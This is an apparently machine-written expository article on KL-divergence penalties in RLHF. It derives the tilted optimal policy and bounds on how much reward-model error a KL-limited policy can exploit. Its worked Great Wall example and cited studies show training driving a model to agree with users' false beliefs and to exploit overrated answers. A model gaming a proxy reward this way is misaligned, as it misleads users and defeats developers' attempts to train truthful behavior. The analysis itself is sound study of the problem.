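# KL divergence as a budget for optimizing a proxy: what PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic bounds guarantee

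## What does it mean to give an optimizer a KL budget?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's choices between answers. The scores only approximate what people want, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier version. They usually measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. A KL budget is a cap on this divergence, for one response or for a whole episode of interaction.

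Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks what else astronauts could see from there. A good answer corrects the mistake, but raters often favor answers that agree with them, so a reward model fitted to their choices can score agreement too highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimal training under a KL penalty makes agreement with false beliefs more common when agreement correlates with an exponential function of the reward among the original model's answers. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and behavior drifted in every configuration they tried.

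Agreement is one of several such errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with that hedge, the models' accuracy in identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, penalized correct answers for being long.

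A policy, such as a language model, gives the probability of each output for each input. The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, which stands in for a true reward that nobody can measure directly. An answer's proxy error is its proxy reward minus its true reward, and an answer is overrated if this error is positive. Training raises the average proxy reward, and finding overrated answers does this just as effectively as finding better ones.

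### KL divergence in numbers

Fix a prompt, and write p(y) for the probability of response y under the reference policy and q(y) for its probability under the trained policy. The KL divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ),

the log ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. Say the reference policy agrees with the false belief 10% of the time and training raises this to 50%. Counting only those two outcomes, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, so the policy has moved half a nat.

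The order of the two distributions matters. Averaging under the reference policy instead gives KL(p ‖ q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. The difference is small here but can be infinite. If a policy drops half of the reference policy's responses, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in the direction RLHF uses, but infinite in the reverse direction. RLHF's direction penalizes the trained policy lightly for dropping responses and heavily for new behavior, and it becomes infinite if the policy produces anything to which the reference policy gives probability zero.

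Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence between the resulting policy and the reference also depends heavily on direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds KL(best-of-n ‖ reference), the direction used in RLHF, by log n − (n−1)/n, and the reverse by n − 1 − log n. For n = 100, these bounds are 3.6 and 94.4 nats. From here on, KL means KL(trained ‖ reference) unless stated otherwise.

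A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. This gives the chain rule: the KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token,

KL(q ‖ p) = E over y from q of Σₜ KL( q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

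The expectation is over openings sampled from the trained policy, so changing the policy's behavior after an opening it never produces adds nothing to the KL divergence.

A KL budget in nats also means little without the length of the text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained one policy to write cheerful 24-token continuations of book excerpts at a target of 10 nats, or about 0.42 nats per token. At the same rate, a 1,000-token answer would come to more than 400 nats. For this reason, theorists often let the cap grow with the length of the text. For example, in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) allow a divergence of mδ for a sequence of m steps, with δ fixed.

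### The RLHF objective and its exact solution

RLHF looks for the policy q that maximizes

E over y from q of r(y) − β · KL(q ‖ p),

averaged over prompts, where r is the proxy reward and β is a positive coefficient. (Some papers, including those of Mroueh and of Shapira and colleagues, write 1/β for the same coefficient, so a large β there means a weak penalty.) If q may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution for each prompt:

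qᵦ(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by an exponential in its reward, and Z rescales the results to sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

The proof starts from the definition of qᵦ, which gives r(y) = β · log( qᵦ(y)/p(y) ) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ qᵦ). The first term does not depend on q. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, qᵦ is the only maximizer. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result this way. The proof requires only that Z be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper limit.

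Proxy reward is true reward plus proxy error, so the formula's multiplier exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and another, exp(error/β), for the error. Halving β squares the error factor. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this factor governs how much true reward a policy loses by training on the proxy.

In an example with invented numbers, the Great Wall question has three possible answers. The reference policy corrects the user with probability 0.6, evades the question with probability 0.3 and agrees with probability 0.1. The true reward is 1 for the correction and 0 for the other two answers. The proxy reward matches the true reward for the first two answers but is 2 for agreement, a proxy error of +2. At β = 1 the three weights are 0.6 · e = 1.63, 0.3 · 1 = 0.30 and 0.1 · e² = 0.74. Dividing each weight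 by their sum, 2.67, gives the row for β = 1 below.

| β | Corrects | Evades | Agrees | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 1.51 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.07 | 1.96 | 0.04 |

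The proxy reward rises with each row of the table. The true reward rises a little at first, because the tilt moves probability away from evasion and some of it goes to the correction. The true reward peaks at a KL near 0.06 nats, then falls sharply as probability concentrates on agreement. Raising the proxy reward past that point is over-optimization, which experiments with real reward models have also found.

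### From a penalty to a cap

The policy qᵦ in each row of the table also has the highest mean proxy reward of any policy whose KL divergence is no greater than the one in that row. A policy with a higher reward and no more KL would score higher than qᵦ on the penalized objective, which is impossible because qᵦ maximizes that objective.

In the example, every cap B between 0 and ln 10 (2.30 nats) also has a matching β, because the divergence rises continuously across that range as β falls from very large values toward zero. At 2.30 nats the policy always agrees, so a higher cap has no effect. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the capped problem has a single solution of this tilted form. At the cap that matches β, a small increase in the cap raises the best attainable proxy reward at a rate of β per nat. For instance, between the rows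 for β = 1 and β = 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 0.34 for an extra 0.51 nats, or 0.67 per nat.

The equivalence holds for a given reward function and set of prompts, and developers who fix β don't know in advance how many nats they have allowed. Doubling the scale of the reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model's scores, but still found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end with quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per step, raising it when the measured KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below. Their targets included 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. Such a controller makes the policy use its whole KL budget, which a cap alone would not require.

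Yang and colleagues cap the divergence for each prompt separately, whereas Mroueh caps the average over prompts. An average of 1 nat allows 10 nats on a tenth of the prompts and no movement on the rest. Using a single β for all prompts tends to produce this unevenness, because the tilt moves the policy furthest on prompts where the proxy rewards of the likely answers differ most.

Real training only approximates the tilted policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest proxy reward reachable at each divergence for a summarization task and a safety task, and compared it with the results of PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms. Both fell well short at every divergence tested, while best-of-n sampling came close. The tilted policy gives the maximum proxy reward for a given number of nats, but it poorly predicts the result of a particular training run. A useful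 guarantee must cover every policy within the KL cap, not only the best one.

### The budget reading

A cap on the KL divergence over whole responses also applies when those responses are grouped by a behavior people worry about, because grouping outcomes can't raise a KL divergence (the data-processing inequality). In the row for β = 0.5, the divergence over three answers is 0.69 nats, and merging correction and evasion into "does not agree" lowers it to 0.59. The inequality also holds for random groupings, as Mroueh notes, so it covers sorting by a human rater who might judge the same response differently on another day.

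If the trained policy's distribution over responses has a KL divergence of at most B nats from the reference policy's, then the same limit applies to the distribution of any property of those responses, such as their length or their agreement with the user. The limit also applies to the distribution of proxy error, even though no one can observe the errors themselves.

This suggests treating the KL penalty as a budget for optimizing the proxy. Ziegler and colleagues had an informal version of this idea, since they used their penalty partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. A more precise claim, which needs testing, is that if a policy can diverge from the reference policy by at most B nats, its average proxy error can exceed the reference policy's by no more than an amount fixed by B and by how the errors are spread over the reference policy's responses. In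 the example, the average error starts at 0.20, reaches 0.35 at 0.05 nats and 1.07 at 0.69 nats, and can never pass 2. Even with that limit, well under one nat was enough to make agreement the most common answer. A budget is useful only if it keeps the limit small at the divergences developers allow.

Learning theory has bounds of similar form. PAC-Bayes bounds, for example, limit how much worse a randomized predictor can do on new cases than on its training data, based on its KL divergence from a distribution fixed before the data arrive. The question is whether such bounds apply to a policy trained against a flawed reward.

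## Where did the KL penalty come from?

The KL penalty is older than language models. It comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system, such as a robot arm, so as to minimize a cost function. Researchers assumed that they knew this function exactly. They added a KL penalty to measure effort and because it made hard problems solvable. Only later was the penalty used to guard against flawed rewards.

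### A price for control

*Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) studies how to control systems that move partly at random. In one example, a drunken spider can walk home over a narrow bridge or take the longer way around a lake. It should take the bridge when sober, but go around when it sways at random, because it might fall in. The controller minimizes a cost that depends on the states the system passes through and the square of the controller's pushes. Finding the best control usually means solving a nonlinear partial differential equation. Kappen made the equation linear by rewriting it in terms of the exponential of the negative cost, suitably scaled. This works only if noise and control act in the same directions, and if pushes are penalized more heavily where there is less noise.

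Kappen wrote his objective without a KL divergence, but Todorov (2009) showed in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* that the penalty on squared pushes is equivalent to one. Over a short time h, noise of amplitude σ makes the system's next position normally distributed, and a push u shifts the mean. The KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted distributions is h‖u‖²/(2σ²), the quadratic effort over that time.

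Todorov had already made KL divergence part of the problem's definition in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). The system has a finite number of states, and its passive dynamics p(x′|x) give the probability of moving from state x to state x′ if nobody intervenes. The controller can replace these with other probabilities u(x′|x), but cannot add transitions that the passive dynamics rule out. The total cost of each step is a state cost q(x) plus KL(u ‖ p). Todorov chose KL divergence because he considered it the most natural measure of the difference between two distributions and because it gave him an exact solution.

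He also described the charge as a payment. Before each step, the controller offers a price of log(u/p) for every possible next state, positive for states it makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The KL divergence is the average amount it pays. In his smallest example, the controller can bias a fair coin, where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average, and forcing tails costs ln 2, or 0.69. A 27% chance of heads gives the lowest total cost, 0.38.

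### Making the Bellman equation linear

When there are many steps, the controller has to weigh the future. The cost-to-go v(x) is the expected total cost from state x onward under the best control. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { KL(u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)) + E over x′ from u of v(x′) }.

The minimum makes this equation nonlinear. Todorov removed it by substituting z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the cost-to-go is small.

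1. Since v(x′) = −log z(x′), the terms in braces combine into the average, under u, of log( u(x′|x) / (p(x′|x) · z(x′)) ).
2. This average would be a KL divergence if the products p · z summed to one. Let G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′) be their actual sum. The braces then equal KL(u ‖ p·z/G) − log G(x).
3. The KL divergence is zero when u = p·z/G, so this is the best control, and the minimum is −log G(x).
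4. The Bellman equation is now −log z(x) = q(x) − log G(x). Exponentiating both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′).

The equations are now linear in z, so we can solve for z with linear algebra. The best control is the tilted distribution from the RLHF problem, with −v(x′) as the reward and β = 1.

Suppose, for example, that a walker is far from home, near home or at home, and pays 1 per step until it arrives. Without control, a walker who is far away stays there or moves near with equal probability. One who is near goes back or arrives home with equal probability. Being home costs nothing, so z(home) = 1, and the other two values solve

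z(far) = e⁻¹ · (½ z(far) + ½ z(near)),

z(near) = e⁻¹ · (½ z(far) + ½).

The first equation gives z(far) = 0.225 · z(near). Putting this into the second gives z(near) = 0.192, and therefore z(far) = 0.043.

| State | z | Cost-to-go, best control | Expected cost, no control | Chance of a step toward home, best control | KL paid per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.043 | 3.14 | 6 | 82% | 0.22 |
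| Near | 0.192 | 1.65 | 4 | 96% | 0.52 |

Forcing the walker straight home from far away would incur a penalty of 2 for the steps and 2 · ln 2 for the control, or 3.39 in total. The best controller has a lower total penalty because it allows some delays and backward steps.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, called such tasks KL control problems. They defined the cost over whole trajectories, as the KL divergence from the uncontrolled distribution of trajectories plus the expected state costs. The best distribution is the uncontrolled one, reweighted by the exponential of each trajectory's negative total state cost, and finding it is a probabilistic inference problem. They used standard inference algorithms to plan how to stack blocks.

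Language models fit this framework exactly. The state is the text so far, and the chosen token determines the next state, so a policy over tokens directly sets the transition probabilities. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* gives Todorov's derivation with rewards in place of costs, a default policy in place of passive dynamics and an adjustable coefficient on the KL term, so its objective is the same as the RLHF objective except for notation.

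### Divergence from the previous policy

Reinforcement learning researchers began limiting KL divergence because they had too little data. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) warned that choosing a policy purely by its measured return can overfit to the actions tried so far and lead the policy to avoid states where only bad actions have been tried. Their method maximizes expected reward while capping the KL divergence between the new policy's distribution over states and actions and that of the observed data. When the method runs repeatedly, the data come from the last policy, so the reference distribution changes with every update. Peters and colleagues left the size of the cap to the user, noting that it depends on the problem and the number of samples and that a very large cap can destroy the policy.

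*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) also measured divergence from the previous policy. It used data from the old policy to estimate how well a new one would do, and this estimate becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge. Each update therefore kept the average KL(old ‖ new) below a small limit. RLHF uses the reverse order. PPO, a later algorithm, usually replaces the limit with clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probabilities outside a narrow band.

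Limiting the size of each update does not limit how far the policy ends up from where it started. Only a penalty or cap measured from a fixed reference does that. In the Great Wall example, suppose that each update multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/20) and rescales them, as the method of Peters and colleagues does in a one-step problem for a suitable cap. No single update moves the policy by more than 0.0013 nats. Ten updates produce the policy that a penalty of β = 2 would give. A hundred produce the policy for β = 0.2, which agrees with the false belief 96% of the time. The divergences of those hundred updates add up to at most 0.13 nats, but the final policy is 2.07 nats from the starting one.

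### A pretrained model as the fixed reference

Jaques, Gu and colleagues brought KL control to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor* (2017). They trained a neural network on melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make its output follow rules of music theory. They also penalized divergence from the pretrained network, which took the place of Todorov's passive dynamics. The rules only partly described a good melody, and the penalty was meant to keep training on them from erasing what the network had learned from real music.

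Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the same penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained the chatbots on a fixed set of recorded conversations, with rewards based on signs such as the sentiment of the user's replies. Without new conversations, an algorithm can't correct its overestimates of the value of responses absent from the data. The penalty made such errors less likely by keeping the chatbots close to a language model trained on human dialogue.

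Ziegler and colleagues followed these two papers when they trained language models on human preferences. Their penalty kept the policy where the reward model is valid and also rewarded varied output. In the style tasks it also helped define the goal, because raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some runs they set a target KL instead of a fixed β.

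In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues penalized the policy's KL divergence from a model they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They wanted the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and from producing summaries too different from those the reward model saw in training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied a KL penalty at each token when training InstructGPT, to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. Even with the penalty, RLHF lowered the model's scores on some public benchmarks, and mixing pretraining text into the updates repaired this better than raising the penalty coefficient β did.

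### Is the penalty Bayesian inference?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley justified the penalty differently in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, even if many others are nearly as good. They argued that this is the wrong goal for a language model, which should represent a whole distribution of text. The penalty turns the task into updating a prior, the reference policy, on evidence from the reward.

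To see how, shift the rewards so that none is above zero, which doesn't change the best policy. Then imagine an event O, "this output is good", whose probability given output y is exp(r(y)/β). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of y given O is proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the tilted policy. For any policy q,

log P(O) ≥ E over y from q of r(y)/β − KL(q ‖ p),

and the gap between the two sides is KL(q ‖ qᵦ). The right-hand side is the RLHF objective divided by β. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, and maximizing it to approximate a posterior is variational inference.

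In the Great Wall example, subtracting 2 from every proxy reward gives −1 for the correction, −2 for evasion and 0 for agreement. At β = 1, the probabilities of "good" are 0.37, 0.14 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives the β = 1 row of the earlier table. The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to false evidence, because it treats agreement with a mistake as certain to be good. The Bayesian reading therefore explains the form of the objective but does not protect against proxy error.

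Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers can first decide what distribution they want and then separately decide how to approximate it, by training or by filtering samples. If the results are bad, developers can ask which of the two steps failed.

Other researchers disputed that the reference distribution should have this role. They argued that a system that acts on its beliefs should usually choose the option that looks best, and that developers who want varied answers should reward variety directly. They saw no special reason to use web text as a prior, so they regarded staying close to it as a shortcut for a goal nobody had specified. They still considered the KL penalty useful for maintaining exploration and for slowing the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up, though a well-tuned PPO might not need it because clipping already limits the rate of change.

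Part of the disagreement is about what people want from a language model. If they want a predictor of text, conditioning its distribution on a desired property is a principled aim, and the reference distribution matters in itself. If they want an agent that searches the web or talks with users, matching a distribution of text is less obviously the goal, because the agent's results also depend on how the world responds. The critics' case also depends on good feedback becoming available. If people can't reliably reward truthfulness on hard questions, staying near existing data is one of the few protections against optimizing bad feedback, and treating KL divergence as a budget is an attempt to quantify that protection.

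### Which recipes still use it?

In 2025, several groups dropped the penalty when training models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) lists DAPO, a widely used training recipe, as an example, and reports the groups' argument that models naturally move far from their starting point as they learn long chains of reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave a reason closer to proxy error in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They argued that RLHF needs the penalty because a learned reward model is accurate only near its training data, and that a rule-based checker does not have this problem. A checker can still be wrong in other ways, for example when a test suite passes faulty code. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model requires.

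NVIDIA kept a small penalty (β = 0.0001) when it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, puzzles and other checkable tasks. Its researchers found that the penalty stabilized training and kept the model's outputs from becoming too uniform too early. They suggested that the arguments for removing the penalty often apply to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already write coherent chains of reasoning. In the plain RLHF objective with this β, one point of reward would offset 10,000 nats of KL divergence. GRPO, the algorithm they used, rescales rewards within each group of answers, so this figure does not apply literally, and the KL term could still come to dominate the loss late in training. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage of training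 rather than over the whole run.

DeepSeek (2025) kept the KL penalty in the training objective for DeepSeek-V3.2 but varied its strength by domain, and reported that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The objective also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, so it limits movement from the previous policy as well as penalizing distance from a fixed one. DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks with rules and general tasks with a reward model that applies a separate rubric to each prompt. A weaker penalty in mathematics fits the argument that checkable rewards need less protection, although DeepSeek justified it only by performance.

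### Did any of these works start from a generalization bound?

Kappen and Todorov took the costs as known, so they did not need a generalization bound, which limits the error from learning on a finite sample. The papers that brought the penalty into RLHF gave practical reasons for it and set its strength by hand or by experiment. The evidence lower bound of Korbak and colleagues also involves no sample; it bounds the probability of an imagined event, and that probability is computed from the reward as given.

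Schulman and colleagues derived a KL penalty from a theorem about performance. The theorem guarantees that a new policy's expected return is at least an estimate based on the states the old policy visits, minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. The penalty covers the error from assuming that both policies visit the same states, which would remain even with unlimited data. The theorem assumes that the reward is correct. The constant was so large that updates would have been tiny, so in practice Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a cap on the average KL.

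The closest link to learning theory is *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Information Loss* (2011), in which Peters, Muelling and colleagues followed up the 2010 work on policy search. Their abstract mentions a "Bayesian bound motivation" for limiting the KL divergence. Yevgeny Seldin, a co-author, was extending PAC-Bayes analysis to sequential data at about that time, according to *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), so a connection to PAC-Bayes is plausible, though the abstract does not mention one. Such a connection would concern a policy's divergence from the data it learned from, where errors come from having too few samples. But a reward model that systematically scores agreement too highly would make the same error with any number of samples.

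## How much proxy error can a KL-limited policy exploit?

A KL cap limits how much a policy can gain from a reward model's errors, even systematic ones. A single formula gives this limit, which holds for every policy within the cap, however the policy was produced. The limit depends only on the KL divergence and how widely the proxy error varies among the reference policy's responses.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

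Take any function h that assigns a number to each response. The Donsker–Varadhan formula relates its average under the trained policy q to an average under the reference policy p:

E over y from q of h(y) ≤ KL(q ‖ p) + log( E over y from p of exp(h(y)) ).

The evidence lower bound from the Bayesian reading of RLHF is the special case h = r/β, and the proof that gave the optimal RLHF policy works for any h. Let t be the reference policy tilted by exp(h), and let Z be the average inside the logarithm above. Then

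KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ t) + E over y from q of h(y) − log Z.

KL(q ‖ t) is never negative, and dropping it leaves the inequality. The two sides are equal when q = t.

This is a change of measure. The right-hand side depends on the trained policy only through its KL divergence from the reference policy. The average on that side is taken under the reference policy, which developers can sample from before training starts.

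### A limit on added error

Write ε(y) for the proxy error of response y and m for its average under the reference policy. Set h(y) = λ · (ε(y) − m), where λ is any positive number, and divide by λ:

E over y from q of ε(y) − m ≤ KL/λ + (1/λ) · log( E over y from p of exp(λ(ε(y) − m)) ).

The left-hand side is the error that training has added. The last term depends on how often the reference policy produces large errors. The errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ if the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality, and distributions with lighter tails meet it for a suitable σ. The right-hand side is then at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2·KL)/σ. This gives

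added error ≤ σ · √(2·KL).

The limit on added error grows with the square root of the KL budget, so it rises fastest when the budget is near zero. With σ = 1, a budget of 0.02 nats allows an added error of up to 0.2. Cutting the budget to a quarter only halves the limit.

Mroueh shows that the inequality also holds for averages over many prompts, with the average divergence under the square root. An average of 1 nat therefore limits the average added error to 1.41σ. But the divergence could be 10 nats on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, which would raise the limit to 4.47σ on that tenth.

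### Errors within a fixed range

If all errors lie in an interval of width M, they are sub-Gaussian with σ = M/2, a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The limit becomes

added error ≤ M · √(KL/2).

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) states this bound for proxy error and proves it another way. The average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2).

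For M = 1, a budget of 0.02 nats allows an added error of up to 0.1, and 0.5 nats allows up to 0.5. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which is the whole range, so the bound is uninformative for budgets of 2 nats or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit that stays below the full range for any finite budget, but at 2 nats it still allows 93% of that range.

In the Great Wall example, the errors range from 0 to 2, so M = 2. The table compares the limit with the error that training on the proxy added, and with the most error any policy at the same divergence could add.

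| KL (nats) | Error added by training | Largest possible | Limit, M·√(KL/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 2.07 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

Training on the proxy adds less error than the worst policy could, because some of the divergence is used to replace evasions with corrections. At 2.07 nats, the two amounts of added error are almost equal.

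The standard deviation of the errors can be too small to use as σ. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.6, which would give a limit of 0.71 at 0.69 nats, but training added 0.87. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition here is about 0.85.

Real training runs go far beyond the range where the bounded version is useful. That version rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 2 nats, and Ziegler and colleagues' 10-nat run, at its average rate, gets there in five tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared training runs with a theoretical limit at divergences of up to 9.14 nats on one task and 7.96 on another, although some of their runs leveled off earlier. The sub-Gaussian version still gives a finite bound at these divergences, but it is large, at 3.5σ for 6 nats and 4.5σ for 10.

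### Normal errors reach the limit

Lowering the sub-Gaussian limit requires further assumptions, because normally distributed errors reach it exactly. Suppose the errors ε are normal with mean m and standard deviation σ under the reference policy, and that we tilt that policy by exp(ε/β). The tilted errors are also normal, with mean m + σ²/β and the same standard deviation. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation σ is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ², which here is σ²/(2β²). Substituting this into the limit gives σ · √(σ²/β²) = σ²/β, which is the increase in mean error from the tilt.

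At 10 nats, such a policy's average response has an error that only about 4 in a million of the reference policy's responses exceed.

This worst case comes from optimizing the error alone, but training optimizes the proxy reward, which is the sum of the true reward and the error. Suppose that under the reference policy the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. With a KL budget of 2 nats, a policy can add at most 2 to the error. The policy that is optimal for the proxy adds only 1.41 and raises the true reward by the same amount, because the two contribute equally to the proxy. A policy can therefore add a large error while also improving the true reward.

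### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies only to the error that training adds to the reference policy's own. If the reference policy already agrees with most false beliefs and the reward model scores that agreement highly, a policy with zero divergence from it will agree with them too.

Nor does the limit promise improvement. Since the proxy reward is the true reward plus the error,

gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − σ · √(2·KL).

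Developers can measure the proxy gain, so with a valid σ they could certify that the true reward improved whenever that gain exceeds the limit on added error. In the Great Wall example, it never does. At 0.05 nats the proxy reward has risen by 0.18 and the limit is 0.30, so the true reward could have fallen by as much as 0.12, though it actually rose by 0.03.

A smaller budget doesn't solve this problem. At small divergences, the best attainable proxy gain is about s · √(2·KL), where s is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The gain and the allowance for error therefore shrink in the same proportion. The certificate can succeed only if σ is smaller than s, which means the reward model must already be fairly accurate on the reference policy's responses.

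A large divergence also does not prove that the error is large. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely responses, one of which the proxy overrates by 1. A policy can move 0.28 nats from the reference, away from the overrated response, and lower its average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy moves only 0.013 nats, but toward that response, and its error rises to 0.40. Wahi also notes that the bound covers best-of-n sampling and prompt changes as well as training, provided someone controls the divergence itself. Capping the number of prompt edits does not control the divergence, because one added line can change a model's behavior substantially.

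The hardest quantity to obtain is σ, because the errors are unobservable. Even a well-trained reward model can have large errors, because it usually learns only from comparisons between responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider a case where raters compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. Adding any constant to the scores of all the step-by-step answers doesn't change the model's predictions for these comparisons. The reward model can therefore fit its data perfectly and still overrate one kind of answer by any amount.

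### Reward gains and the true reward

Mroueh applied the inequality to the reward itself. Earlier experiments had found that the proxy reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. He showed that if the reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy, the gain is at most σ · √(2·KL), whatever the training algorithm. He assumed a sub-Gaussian reward rather than a bounded one because most reward models end in a linear layer, whose output has no built-in limits.

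The ceiling rises if the reference policy's rewards have somewhat heavier tails. For sub-gamma distributions, it gains an extra term, c · KL, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the ceiling at 10 nats is 9.5 instead of 4.5. Mroueh suggests looking for reference policies with such rewards, since they leave more room for improvement. For proxy error, the same term allows more exploitation, and even heavier tails can remove the ceiling.

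He also tightened the ceiling for cases where the trained policy's rewards are known to vary little. The simplest version of the tighter ceiling replaces σ² · KL(trained ‖ reference) with the trained policy's own σ² times KL(reference ‖ trained), whenever that is smaller. The improvement can be slight. If training moves the rewards from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the ceiling falls from 2.15 to 2.10.

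Mroueh then asked how much of a proxy gain carries over to the true reward. Let q* be the policy that would result from training on the true reward with the same β. In the notation used here, his result for the optimal policy is

gain in true reward ≤ gain in proxy reward − β · log( E over y from q* of exp((ε(y) − m)/β) ).

The subtracted term lies between the average and the maximum of ε(y) − m over the responses of q*. It is large when the reward model overrates some responses a well-trained policy would give. Mroueh uses this to explain why the true reward drops in experiments when optimization goes too far.

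The explanation is incomplete because the inequality only gives an upper bound on the true gain. At β = 0.5 in the Great Wall example, the proxy gain is 0.71 and the subtracted term is 0.17, so the true gain is at most 0.53. The true reward fell by 0.17, which the inequality allows but does not predict.

His result for best-of-n sampling bounds the true gain from above and below, under a stronger assumption. If the proxy error on every response is at most b in absolute value, the true gain differs from the proxy gain by at most 2b times the total variation distance between the two policies. This bound is 0.94b for n = 4 and 1.89b for n = 100, and it never exceeds 2b for any n. A developer who knew b could therefore certify an improvement whenever the proxy gain was more than 2b, but knowing b requires a limit on the reward model's error for every response, which is a demanding requirement.

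### An exact formula for the gain

The inequalities so far give ceilings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the exact reward gain of the optimal policy at a given β:

gain = β · ( KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q) ).

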